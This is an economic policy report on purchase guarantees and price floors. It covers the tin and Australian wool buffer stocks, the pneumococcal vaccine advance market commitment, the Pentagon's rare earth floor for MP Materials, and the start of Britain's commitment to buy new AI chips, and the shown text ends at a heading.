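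Many creditors had assumed that the member governments would pay. Britain's trade minister told Parliament that Britain was prepared to accept its share of the liabilities (Hansard, 1986), but Indonesia and Thailand vetoed a rescue, and the creditors sued. They argued that the council had no legal existence apart from its members, that members shared its debts as partners in a firm do, or that it had acted as their agent. The Court of Appeal rejected all three arguments in 1988, with one of the three judges dissenting, though it called the members "at least morally obliged" to pay. The House of Lords agreed with the majority in 1989, in a group of appeals that included *JH Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd v Department of Trade and Industry*, holding that the council was a separate legal entity and that nothing in the treaty made its members liable. The creditors settled for about 40% of their claims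 in December 1989.

The Australian government had guaranteed the wool scheme's debt in writing, so the scheme's lenders were in a far better position than those who had lent to the tin scheme. An auditing firm or data-centre operator that invests because a new public agency has promised to buy from it should check whether that promise binds the state itself.

### Why traders sell faster as the money runs down

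Buffer stocks have often failed suddenly. Salant's *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack* notes that speculators attacked earlier stocks of gold, silver and tin. Usually, an agency is holding a price down, and traders who expect its stock to run out buy whatever is left. An agency holding a price up can run out of cash instead.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a metal's long-run price is £100 a tonne, and that at this price mines produce and factories use 1m tonnes a year. An agency with £60m sets a price floor of £120, so it can afford to buy 500,000 tonnes. In the first year it has to buy only 40,000 tonnes. The surplus grows to 120,000 tonnes in the second year and 200,000 in each later year, as new mines open and factories switch to other materials. The money runs out after about three years and eight months.

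But merchants and factories also hold 300,000 tonnes. They expect the price to drop to £70 if the floor goes, since the new mines will still be running and the agency will have a large stock to sell. A little over two months into the third year, the agency has just enough money left to buy all 300,000 tonnes. After that it can't buy everything, and whoever hasn't sold will be left with metal worth £50 less than the floor, so every holder has a reason to sell first. If they all sell, the scheme ends about 18 months early, and the agency owns metal that cost £60m and is worth £35m.

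Factories can cause the same result by running down their stocks and waiting, as the wool buyers did. From March 1985, the tin council let its manager trade below the floor, partly to punish speculators who were betting against it. Neither the wool nor the tin record shows how much of the final buying came from such bets and how much from a true surplus.

Nobody can stockpile audits or computing hours and then sell them all to an agency at once. In a run on a guarantee for either, firms would more likely rush to sign up before the budget ran out.

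### Price, control or bad luck

Luck played some part in both collapses. *The liberalisation of the Australian wool industry* (1995) blames weak demand in the wider economy as well as the high floor, and Abbott and Merrett accept that forecasters missed the recession of 1990–92. But about two-thirds of the final wool stockpile was already in store by June 1990, and mills had reason to switch fibres regardless of the economy. Mallory accepts that the tin council might have survived with different exchange rates. A House of Commons committee that investigated the collapse concluded instead that the buffer stock would eventually have needed unlimited money, because the council controlled only about half of the world's tin. The committee's argument is more convincing, because a more favourable exchange rate would not have stopped Brazil's mines from producing.

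Abbott and Merrett treat the 1987 law that gave growers control of the wool price floor as the main cause. The timing only partly supports this explanation. The largest single increase, to 870 cents, came a year after the change, but the floor had already risen from 508 to 620 cents in April 1987, when the bill was still before Parliament. Bardsley uses the mathematics of financial options to explain why the industry chose policies that destroyed its scheme. A debt guarantee works rather like an option, since growers gain if a high floor holds and lenders can turn to the state if it doesn't. Farmers who also raised crops had even less to lose, because they could switch out of wool more easily than specialists.

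Some growers' leaders, though, particularly in Western Australia, argued against the size of the increase, as Richardson points out in *Expensive Lessons for Government and Rural Industry from the Wool Stockpile*. Consuming countries held half the votes in the tin council, and the price still went too high. In both bodies, producers could block a cut. If auditing firms could do the same with a guaranteed audit fee, the fee would probably be just as hard to lower.

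### Would a different floor have lasted?

Abbott and Merrett think that the wool scheme would probably have survived with a floor of 508 or 645 cents. Defending 870 cents would have meant adding to the stockpile for another twenty years. Their case is stronger for 508 than for 645, since the average price fell to 519 cents in 1992–93. But prices would have been somewhat higher if a lower floor had drawn in less wool and left no stockpile to sell.

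Theory also gives reason to doubt that such schemes can last. Townsend (1977), in *The Eventual Failure of Price Fixing Schemes*, proved that in a model with random supplies, a buffer stock that fixes a price will fail with probability 1, whatever the price and however large the starting stock. The proof relies on the fact that a random walk will reach any limit, given enough time. It does not establish whether a cautious scheme would last five years or fifty. Simulations in *Was It Possible to Stabilise the Price of Wool?* suggest that a wool price floor proposed in 1925 would have run out of capital in the depression that followed.

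An automatic rule could lower the floor without a vote. Suppose the floor in the metal example is 90% of the average market price over the previous three years, and it starts at £120 after a boom with prices of about £133. It then falls to £116, £111, £104 and, in the fifth year, £99. If the surplus shrinks in proportion, the agency spends a total of about £32m, so its £60m is enough.

Traders would see each cut coming, however. A merchant who knows the floor is about to fall from £116 to £111 will sell to the agency the day before. Smaller and more frequent steps would make this less profitable. The same formula would also have raised the wool floor after the boom of the late 1980s, though more slowly than the growers did. A legislature can also suspend a formula at any time, as Congress did with its automatic adjuster for milk.

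## The advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines

In 2009 a group of donors set aside $1.5bn to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. This sum limited their commitment, whereas the wool and tin agencies had promised to buy whatever producers brought them, without knowing what that would cost. Once a supplier had used up its share of the money, it had to keep selling at a low price for the rest of a ten-year contract. The donors worked through Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, and intended the scheme as a pilot for advance market commitments in general.

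### Why firms wouldn't build for poor countries

Pneumococcus is the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Rich countries got a vaccine in 2000, but it didn't cover all the strains common elsewhere, and middle-income countries paid $30 to $40 for it. The vaccine took nine years to reach the countries that Gavi supports.

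Two vaccines with better coverage were in late trials by 2007. Their makers could expect good sales in rich countries, but supplying poor countries too meant adding expensive capacity for customers who could pay at most a few dollars a dose. The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, add in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that demand understates a vaccine's value because vaccination also protects unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of disease.

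They also stress hold-up, the risk that a buyer will bargain a firm down once it has built its factory. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a dose is worth $10 to the buyer and costs $2 to make, and that the factory adds $5 a dose. Building it would create a gain of $3 a dose for the two sides to share. But if they negotiate afterwards, the $5 is already spent, so they bargain over the $8 between the dose's value and its running cost. An even split gives a price of $6, which leaves the firm $4 a dose to cover the $5 factory cost. Expecting this loss, the firm builds a smaller factory or none. If the buyer signs a contract at $7.50 before the factory is built, the firm makes 50 cents a dose and the buyer gains $2.50.

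### The contract

Italy pledged $635m, Britain pledged $485m, and Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged the rest. The World Bank held the donors' payments on its balance sheet and backed the full $1.5bn, so manufacturers didn't have to guess whether a future Italian government, for example, would still be willing to pay.

To qualify, a vaccine had to match a "target product profile", which specified such things as the strains covered and the packaging. An independent committee decided whether it did. UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, then called for supply offers. According to Gavi's *How it works*, a manufacturer had to promise a certain number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the fund equal to its share of the overall target of 200m doses a year.

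UNICEF paid out each firm's share as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, so the firm earned up to $7 per dose. For later doses, the firm received only the capped price, known as the tail price. Gavi paid most of the tail price from its ordinary budget, and countries made a copayment as low as 20 cents. Of the 73 eligible countries, only those that already gave a basic vaccine to at least 70% of children could join.

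The contracts guaranteed very little volume. UNICEF committed to buy 20% of a year's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For a supplier of 30m doses a year, that comes to 13.5m doses out of 300m, or less than 5%. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) reports that manufacturers considered the guarantee irrelevant. They relied on Gavi's demand forecasts instead, and carried most of the volume risk.

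### What one supplier could earn

In March 2010 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30m doses a year. Each firm's share of the $1.5bn fund was $225m (30/200 of the total), enough to pay the $3.50 top-up on about 64m doses.

At full output, a firm would use up its top-up in a little over two years. Over the whole contract, it would receive $1,050m from the tail price (300m doses × $3.50) and $225m from the top-up, for a total of $1,275m, or $4.25 a dose. Both firms later cut their tail prices. GSK's fell to $3.05 in 2017, and if half of its doses came after the cut, its revenue would be about $68m lower and its average price about $4.03.

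Paying the subsidy early made it worth more. At a discount rate of 10%, $225m paid on the first 64m doses has a present value of about $194m, compared with $138m if UNICEF had spread it evenly over ten years. Each firm's share of the subsidy depended on how much vaccine it promised to supply, which gave firms a reason to build large factories. A firm that promised only 15m doses a year would have received half as much, $112.5m.

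### Doses, children and deaths averted

Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 lists seven supply agreements with GSK and Pfizer. The Serum Institute of India, a low-cost manufacturer, signed the eighth in June 2020.

| Supplier | Agreements signed | Doses promised a year | Share of the fund | Tail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 2010, 2011, 2013 | 72m | $540m | $3.50, later $3.05 |
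| Pfizer | 2010, 2011, 2013, 2018 | 93m | $697.5m | $3.50, later $2.90 for four-dose vials |
| Serum Institute | 2020 | 10m | $75m | $2.00 |

That left $187.5m of the fund unallocated. Donors moved the remaining money to Covid-19 work when the scheme closed, according to a news report cited in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

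UNICEF ordered 7m doses in 2010, 100m in 2014 and 161m in 2019. Orders fell to 139m in 2020, according to the scheme's final annual report (Precision Vaccinations, 2021). By the end of 2019, 60 countries had introduced the vaccine and about 225m children had received it. About 48% of children in Gavi countries were getting the full course, compared with 47% worldwide. India, by far the largest eligible country, didn't start until 2017, and then only in a few states.

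Gavi estimates, based on models, that the vaccinations prevented more than 700,000 deaths by the end of 2020. None of the field studies that Boston Consulting Group considered had measured deaths directly, because establishing why a child died is hard and expensive where there are few medical records. But the studies did find large falls in disease. One in Kenya recorded a 95% drop in serious infections from the strains that the vaccine covers.

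### The comparison with rotavirus

There was no control group of countries that could buy the same vaccine without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues therefore compare it with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi was buying over a similar period by ordinary means. For each vaccine, they divide coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. The pneumococcal ratio reached one almost five years sooner. They then estimate how many children would have missed out each year if it had risen as slowly as the rotavirus ratio:

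Children missed = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × world pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries

For example, if the ratios were 0.9 and 0.5, world coverage was 40% and there were 80m infants, the answer for that year would be 12.8m children. Using the real figures for years two to ten after each vaccine's introduction, they get a total of 67m children. They multiply this by three doses per child and 0.063 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, or years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) saved per dose, which gives more than 12m DALYs.

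This depends on rotavirus being a fair comparison. Kremer and colleagues considered six vaccines and had reasons for dropping the others, including that three were old products. But a well-funded campaign had spent years persuading health ministries that pneumococcal disease mattered, and WHO recommended pneumococcal vaccination worldwide in 2007, before the contracts existed. The ratio also rises faster if richer countries are slow to adopt a vaccine. In a note in *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed public reviews of the paper, an organiser called for robustness checks on the paper's estimates.

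Boston Consulting Group also found that infants in Gavi countries were 1.7 times as likely to get the pneumococcal vaccine as those in the 50 next-richest countries. Gavi countries were behind the same group on rotavirus vaccination, so Gavi's usual support can't fully explain the pneumococcal result. This comparison helps the scheme's case, but the consultants concluded that they couldn't credit the results to the commitment alone. By March 2015, Gavi had spent $1.18bn of its ordinary money on the vaccine, more than the $851m that had come from the fund. A later evaluation published by Gavi found it plausible that demand would have been high without the commitment.

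The scheme may have been worth its cost even if it caused only part of the difference. By the end of 2019 Gavi had allocated $1.24bn of the fund. If the commitment accounts for all 67m extra children, that is about $18 a child. Adding $10.50 for three doses at the original tail price brings the cost to roughly $150 per DALY. If it accounts for a tenth of them, the cost is about $1,030 per DALY. That is still below $1,638, the average yearly income per head in Gavi countries in 2009 and WHO's threshold for calling a treatment highly cost-effective there. But it is about twelve times the $83 per DALY that an earlier study estimated for the vaccine programme itself, so in that case the donors might have done better with another health programme.

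### Paying for vaccines that already existed

MSF objects that the donors chose a disease for which a vaccine was already on sale and two improved versions were nearly finished. The evaluations support this. GSK's and Pfizer's products arrived on the dates the companies had expected before the scheme, and neither evaluation found that the scheme sped up research elsewhere. Gavi (2020) still credited the commitment with encouraging research, and quoted one of its managing directors, Aurelia Nguyen, as saying that the commitment had achieved everything it set out to do.

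Kremer and colleagues reply that the scheme aimed to get enough factories built, because the product was already so close to market. The evidence that it did so is stronger for Pfizer than for GSK. Pfizer put $200m into a plant in Ireland in 2011 and attributed the decision to the scheme's orders. GSK spent $510m on a plant in Singapore, but it had decided to build it in 2004, before donors had announced any commitment. GSK had assumed it would sell to Gavi countries at prices like those it later received, so it may have been expecting a similar commitment. The scheme also led both firms to develop four-dose vials, which take up less space in clinic refrigerators.

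Even as a way to build capacity, the commitment was slow to work. From 2010 to 2015 shipments were 14% below the contracted amount, mainly because of production problems between 2012 and 2014. Countries that had hoped to introduce the vaccine in 2012 waited on average more than a year for supplies. MSF counts 23 delayed introductions and 26m children born without access to the vaccine as a result. Kremer and colleagues maintain that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were worse, but Boston Consulting Group found that UNICEF rated the supply of both vaccines about equally poor.

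UNICEF contributed to the shortage. In each of the first three rounds, it awarded less than the full forecast to keep money back for a third supplier that might bring prices down. GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded more cautiously than they might have. The third supplier, the Serum Institute, didn't qualify until December 2019. Its price of $2 was nearly a third below Pfizer's. The money held back may have encouraged it to persist, though it had also received research grants from the Gates Foundation. Few countries have switched to its vaccine. Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) counts nine low- and middle-income countries that use the cheapest vaccine.

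Overestimates of demand also caused problems. Countries sometimes bought up to 20% less than they had said they needed at the start of the year. Some of the manufacturers' staff stopped trusting the forecasts and planned to produce less. A government that wanted auditing firms to hire ahead of demand would face the same problem if it offered them forecasts instead of orders.

### Whether $3.50 was too much

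GSK and Pfizer took 82% of the fund. MSF argues that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs to negotiate a good price, and might have set the ceiling below $3.50 if they had known more. In 2020 it urged Gavi to renegotiate with both firms, whose prices were then at least 36% above the Serum Institute's. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the two original firms would probably have joined for less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell. But they point out that poorer countries in the Americas, outside the scheme, were paying $12 or more. A 2013 evaluation by the consultancy Dalberg, summarised by the Center for Global Development, estimated the firms' annual return on their investment at 10% to 20%. A 10% return is not much more than a drug company would want from any risky project, but a 20% return suggests that donors could have paid less.

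The economists' main defence is that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much. If Gavi had offered $2, it would have saved $1.50 a dose, enough to buy about 0.0009 DALYs of health elsewhere at $1,638 per DALY. But if the firms had refused, children would have lost 0.063 DALYs for each missing dose. Gavi could have bought 0.002 DALYs elsewhere with the unspent money, leaving a net loss of 0.061. The lower offer is therefore worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 0.0009 ÷ 0.061, or about 1.5%.

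This result depends heavily on what else the money could buy. At $150 per DALY, a price in their own table, the $2 offer is worth making if the chance of refusal is 25% or less. For an organisation whose pneumococcal programme costs $83 per DALY, $150 seems more realistic than $1,638. The calculation also treats a refusal as final, although UNICEF could have made a better offer after a delay. A sponsor unsure of suppliers' costs has good reason to pay somewhat more than may be necessary, but these numbers don't show that the extra had to be $1.50 a dose.

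### Near and distant products

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed advance commitments in 2004 for vaccines that did not yet exist, such as one for malaria. Research on such a vaccine will probably fail, so the sponsor has to offer a reward large enough to justify the risk. A firm that spends $100m on research with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a profit of $1bn from a successful product to break even. If the sponsor sets aside half its fund for a later competitor, it needs a fund twice as large to offer the first firm the same reward. Kremer and Glennerster therefore preferred to concentrate the money on one winner and rely on the price cap to protect buyers afterwards.

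The sponsor of a distant product can't judge which research will work and may not know exactly what to ask for, so the copayment's role as a "kill switch" matters most for these products. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, for example, a vaccine that met every specification would be useless, but the sponsor would owe nothing as long as no country ordered it.

Trials have usually shown what a near product can do, and the sponsor is mainly unsure how much it costs to make. The sponsor can tie payment to promised supply, as the pneumococcal contracts did, and the copayment matters less as a test. Kremer and colleagues suggest that a lower copayment might have brought India in sooner. AI safety audits would mostly count as near products because firms already carry them out, so a sponsor would be paying for more staff and secure facilities. The choice is less obvious for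 Britain's commitment to buy new AI chips, or for proposals to buy AI safety tools that don't exist yet.

Kremer and colleagues think commitments to buy products in early development could bring larger benefits, but political pressures favour products that are nearly finished. A firm with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby, including for a specification that excludes its rivals, and politicians want results while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, covering both kinds of product.

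It is also doubtful that a promise to buy is enough alone to produce a difficult new product. Worldwide sales of pneumococcal vaccine were on course to reach $6.5bn in 2015, more than four times the entire fund, yet no third manufacturer had entered the market. Boston Consulting Group recommended combining purchase commitments with grants and technical help for early-stage products.

### Covid-19 vaccines

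During the pandemic, governments and charities often paid before they knew whether a vaccine would work. Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before building most of their capacity, as Kremer explains in Chicago Policy Review's *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World*, and waiting would have led to many deaths. In August 2020 the Gates Foundation provided $150m of "at-risk" funding through Gavi so that the Serum Institute could start making up to 100m doses of unproven vaccines, priced at no more than $3 each (Serum Institute of India, 2020). If the vaccines had failed, the money spent making them would have been lost, whereas the pneumococcal fund paid only for doses of an approved product. The American order from Pfizer was more like the pneumococcal fund, because payment depended on regulators' approval. COVAX, an international programme that Gavi helped to run, eventually delivered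 2bn doses to 146 economies, according to Gavi's *Protecting Our Future*, but African countries were among the last to get early supplies. DevelopmentAid's *Gavi proposes US$ 189 million in new incentives to boost vaccine manufacturing* reports that Gavi has since proposed to buy up to 70m doses directly from African manufacturers once their vaccines reach the market. Gavi would then bear some of the risk of low sales volumes, which it had left with GSK and Pfizer under the pneumococcal commitment.

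## The Pentagon's price floor for rare earths

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense promised a single company, MP Materials, a minimum price for its main product for ten years. It also guaranteed buyers for every magnet made at a factory the company had yet to build, so it took on volume risk as well as price risk.

MP Materials runs the only rare earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass, California. Its main product is NdPr, a mixture of the metals neodymium and praseodymium used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and fighter jets. China has more than 90% of the world's capacity for processing rare earths.

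### What the Pentagon agreed to

The Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for NdPr, whether the company sells it or stockpiles it (MP Materials, 2025). This was more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark price at the time, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). The guarantee took effect on 1 October 2025.

The Pentagon also lent MP Materials $150m to expand its refining and paid $400m for preferred shares, which it can convert into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. A ten-year warrant lets it buy more shares at the same price. Together, the preferred shares and the warrant equal 15% of the ordinary shares that existed at the time, enough to make the Pentagon the largest shareholder. In return, the company stopped selling to China, which had provided most of its revenue for years, according to CNA's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens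 after halting sales to Chinese customers*.

The new magnet factory, known as 10X, should start commissioning in late 2028. For ten years after the factory is built, the Pentagon will buy any magnets that it doesn't let the company sell to others. It will pay cost price for them and then top up the factory's earnings to an agreed annual level (Deese, Khan and Reese, 2026, *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience*). If sales to other customers lift earnings above that level, the Pentagon will take the first $30m of the excess and half of the rest. It would collect $40m of a $50m excess, for example.

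This gives the factory little reason to control its costs when its profit is near the agreed level. An extra $1m of profit just below that level reduces the top-up by $1m, and an extra $1m just above it goes to the Pentagon. A government would create the same problem if it guaranteed an auditing firm's profits instead of its fee per audit.

### The formula at two prices

The floor for NdPr works differently because it depends on a market price. Each quarter, the Pentagon compares $110 with a benchmark taken from an index published by Asian Metal, a price-reporting service. If the benchmark is lower, it owes the company:

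Payment = ($110 − benchmark price) × kilograms sold or stockpiled

Suppose the benchmark is $70 a kilogram and the company sells 1,000 tonnes, or 1m kilograms, in a quarter. The Pentagon pays $40 × 1m = $40m. If customers pay the benchmark price, the company receives $110m in total.

If the benchmark is $130 a kilogram, neither side pays anything at first. Once 10X reaches full capacity, the company must pay the Pentagon 30% of the amount above $110, according to a filing by MP Materials (2025). That comes to 0.3 × $20 × 1m kilograms = $6m, which leaves the company with $124 a kilogram.

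The agreement therefore starts as a deficiency payment and later becomes a lopsided contract for difference, in which the Pentagon covers all of any shortfall but collects less than a third of any gain. Deese and colleagues assume that 10X will reach full capacity in 2030. If so, the Pentagon will have covered shortfalls for more than four years before it can share in gains.

As under Britain's electricity contracts, the payment doesn't depend on the price the company itself gets, so the company still has a reason to bargain hard with customers. Output it stockpiles also earns the $40 payment, but the company must eventually find a buyer for it.

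### Payments so far

In the last quarter of 2025, MP Materials recorded $51.0m of income from the guarantee, more than the $34.9m it made from selling NdPr (MP Materials, 2026). It sold 562 tonnes at an average of about $62 a kilogram, about $48 below the floor. At $48 a kilogram, a payment of $51.0m corresponds to more than 1,000 tonnes, but the company refined only 718. The rest was probably NdPr in concentrated ore, which the guarantee also covers and which the company now stockpiles instead of selling to China.

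Prices then rose sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, MP Materials sold 1,020 tonnes at an average of about $99, and its income from the guarantee dropped to $8.1m (MP Materials, 2026). That income totalled about $68m for the first nine months of 2026 (Das, 2026, *MP's Q3 Revenues Jump 176%*), bringing the Pentagon's cost for the floor's first full year to about $119m. The company has recorded these sums as owed to it, and the cash may arrive later.

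MP Materials expects to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the final quarter of 2026 at roughly $100 a kilogram and to receive another $8 a kilogram from the Pentagon, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026). The total of $108 is slightly less than the guaranteed price. Unless rounding explains the gap, the company is selling a little below the benchmark.

### What ten years might cost

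Deese and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole agreement by simulating 1,000 paths for the price of NdPr in each of three scenarios. The table gives their results in present value, with rounded totals. Negative figures are gains for the government.

| Part of the agreement | No long-run price growth | Middle scenario | Prices grow 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdPr price floor | $2.1bn | $1.5bn | $1.1bn |
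| Magnet factory earnings | $440m | $280m | $100m |
| Loan | $7m | $7m | $7m |
| Shares and warrant | $200m | −$360m | −$360m |
| Total | $2.7bn | $1.5bn | $0.9bn |

In the middle scenario, the long-run price rises by 6% a year at first. The actual price rose much faster in 2026, so the floor has probably cost less so far than the estimate implied. But neodymium prices also jumped in 2011 and 2021–22, and fell back both times. The company expects to produce about 6,500 tonnes a year at full capacity. At that output, each $10 per kilogram that the benchmark is below $110 would cost the Pentagon $65m a year.

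The estimated gain on the shares now looks too high. Deese and colleagues valued the warrant at about $560m when the shares traded at around $60. In November 2026 the shares traded at about $35, so using the warrant to buy some 11 million shares at $30.03 would have brought a profit of less than $60m. The warrant is worth more than that because the Pentagon can wait until 2035 to use it, but it can no longer be counted on to offset much of the subsidy. Deese and colleagues also point out that the share price had risen largely because of the guarantee, so the government was partly profiting from its own spending.

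Their middle estimate equals about 90% of the investment needed for the company's mine, refinery and magnet factories. By the same measure, they estimate federal support for the chipmaker Intel at 25% to 33% and the subsidy in a 2010 government loan to Tesla at 17%.

### Why the Pentagon offered a floor

The main argument for the floor is that Chinese producers can push the price below a new competitor's costs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new refinery needs $90 a kilogram to cover its costs and repay its lenders. Even if the price is $100 when the refinery applies for a loan, no careful bank will lend if Chinese producers can cut the price to $60 by the time the refinery opens. A government grant would help build the refinery but wouldn't keep it running. According to Reuters' *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (2026), low prices for cobalt,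 lithium, nickel and other minerals have already driven some Western companies out of business.

With the guarantee in place, two banks committed to provide MP Materials with $1bn for the magnet factory. Deese and colleagues criticise much of the agreement but accept that the government has good reason to bear long-term price risk in this market. They also think a price guarantee suits the problem better than buying shares, because a shareholding does not steady a refinery's income.

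They warn, however, that China could still flood the market and leave the American government with the bill. That would be expensive for China too. The 6,500 tonnes of NdPr that MP Materials hopes to produce each year would be 10% to 15% of current world supply, so if Chinese refiners supply 90% of the world's NdPr, they sell roughly 39,000 to 59,000 tonnes a year. Cutting the price by $10 a kilogram would cost them between $390m and $590m a year, and the Pentagon $65m. Chinese magnet makers would get some of that back through cheaper materials, but the refiners would lose a lot of money and the price floor would still keep MP Materials in business.

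### One company, without an auction

Deese and colleagues object most strongly to the choice of a single company. The agreement exposes the government to one firm's problems, and it gives other firms a reason to lobby for deals of their own instead of competing on cost. It could also hurt those firms directly, because when prices are low, unsupported producers have to cut back while MP Materials can keep producing at full capacity and add to the surplus.

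High prices have hidden this effect so far. Lynas, an Australian producer, increased its revenue by 55% in the quarter to September 2026, partly because NdPr was more expensive. MP Materials' chief executive, James Litinsky, told investors in November 2025 that most rival projects "simply will not work at virtually any price". He has an interest in saying so, but the two other American firms planning to both mine and refine NdPr were still years from commercial production, so MP Materials was the Pentagon's only option for American NdPr in the 2020s.

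Britain sets the guaranteed price, or strike price, in most of its electricity contracts for difference by auction. Developers submit sealed bids for the price they would accept, and the government takes the cheapest bids until it reaches its budget. The strike price for offshore wind fell from between £114 and £120 per megawatt-hour in the 2015 auction to about £37 in 2022, both in 2012 prices. Cheaper turbines account for much of the fall, but the auctions passed the savings on to customers. Ministers negotiated the contract for the Hinkley Point C nuclear station with its developer and agreed to £92.50 per megawatt-hour, also in 2012 prices, without rival bids for comparison. Auctions can also fail, as in 2023, when the government set its maximum price so low that no offshore wind developer bid.

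Deese and colleagues want Congress to set up something similar for rare earth refining. Companies would compete for contracts that guarantee a price on a limited volume. Annual spending would be capped, and support would taper off once a plant is running steadily. They concede that most or all of the money would still go to MP Materials in the near term. A lone bidder can ask for the maximum price, so an auction held in 2025 might not have produced a better deal than negotiation did. An auction would probably work better for AI safety audits, which several firms already offer.

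### Whether the promise will hold

When MP Materials announced the agreement, it warned investors that Congress might not fund it and that Congress, the courts or the executive might find part of it "unauthorized, void or voidable". Companies routinely list remote risks in such statements, but a ten-year promise will outlast the administration that made it, and a later administration may have other priorities. The donors to the pneumococcal vaccine fund dealt with a similar worry by having the World Bank back their pledges.

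The Pentagon's shareholding gives MP Materials some protection, because a government that broke the agreement would reduce the value of its own investment. One objection is that the shareholding may also make it harder for the Pentagon to cut off support if the company performs badly, or to treat its competitors fairly. Authorisation by Congress, as Deese and colleagues recommend, would give lenders a firmer promise without making the state a shareholder.

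### Looking for a price that China doesn't set

The floor depends on an index that follows the Chinese market. If China restricted exports, NdPr could be scarce elsewhere and still cheap in China. If the benchmark were $70 a kilogram and Western customers paid $100, the government would add the $40 difference between the benchmark and the $110 floor, and MP Materials would collect $140. The company's recent sales at slightly below the benchmark suggest that this isn't happening now. The Pentagon also had few alternatives, since buyers and sellers of such minerals mostly deal privately and tie their contracts to Chinese prices. A price floor for computing time would face a similar difficulty, because computing time has no settled price of its own.

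In 2026 the American government tried to extend price floors to other minerals and countries. In January, Reuters reported that the government was "moving away" from price floors, according to the Atlantic Council's *US critical minerals policy goes collaborative with FORGE* (2026). But on 4 February Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc to support them. S&P Global's *US proposes critical minerals trade zones, price floors to secure supply chains* (2026) reports that members would agree on a reference price for each mineral and use adjustable tariffs to stop imports from undercutting it.

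Under such a scheme, if the reference price were $110 and a shipment arrived at $70, the importer would pay a $40 tariff. Manufacturers would then pay $110 for materials, whereas under the MP Materials agreement they can keep buying at $70 and taxpayers cover the difference. Manufacturers could avoid the tariff by importing finished parts instead. Reuters notes, for example, that the United States doesn't routinely import lithium carbonate but does import phones made with it.

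That month the United States also agreed with Mexico, and separately with Japan and the European Union, to explore price floors at the border. By June, governments had announced more than 50 mineral agreements in 18 months, but few had "teeth" (Jamasmie, 2026, *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth*).

The talks ran into trouble over who would pay the higher prices and who would set them. American officials wanted to use an AI model developed for the Pentagon, which estimates what a metal would cost without Chinese market manipulation. European officials feared this would give Washington too much influence, and an official at the European Investment Bank told Reuters that an index based on real European sales would be better. American companies also disagreed among themselves. The National Mining Association, their trade group, preferred tax credits and other incentives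 to extensive price-fixing. In August S&P Global published draft benchmark prices for NdPr and four other minerals, and the American trade representative said the prices would inform the negotiations, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *S&P Global lança referência de preço para minerais críticos; EUA elogiam iniciativa*.

The government had more success with measures that didn't need allies. In February it announced Project Vault, a stockpile of about $12bn to supply manufacturers in a shortage. A $10bn loan from the US Export-Import Bank covers most of the cost, and private investors provide about $1.67bn, according to Mondaq's *US-Led Efforts To Coordinate Critical Minerals Trade Policies Take Shape*. Deese and colleagues report a concern that purchases for the stockpile could compete with those of European and Asian manufacturers and raise their costs, while the US is asking their governments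 to join a trading bloc.

In June, Reuters described MP Materials' price floor as the only one the American government had granted. The government has mostly supported other mining companies with loans and share purchases. In August, President Trump imposed a minimum import price of $21 a kilogram on polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells and computer chips. Mondaq's *Recent Executive Actions Affecting Critical Minerals And Materials* (2026) lists further minimum prices for wafers, solar cells and solar modules, which make it harder to avoid the floor by importing products made from polysilicon.

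## Britain's commitment to buy new AI chips

In November 2025 the British government offered to be the first customer for start-ups designing new AI chips, and set aside up to £100m, which it raised to £150m in June 2026. It has promised to buy from firms that can meet a performance standard, whereas the Pentagon picked its rare earth supplier before promising a price. By early December 2026 the British government did not appear to have published the standard or announced a winner.

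### From £100m to £150m

The chips are for inference, which means running trained AI models. Nvidia dominates this market. The government wanted to help British start-ups with good products that "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment", according to its announcement, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, reported that ministers had modelled the promise on Britain's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines. Liz Kendall, the minister in charge at the time, conceded that £100m "sounds small". The Budget that month presented the promise as the first of several such commitments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

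The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) increased the commitment to £150m in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The money is part of a £750m budget for a public supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip. Another £250m will go on a later purchase of specialised hardware. The remaining £350m is for chips from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine. The first phase, using the chips bought under the commitment, should go live in early 2028, and the second in the financial year 2029–30.

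### How the purchase should work

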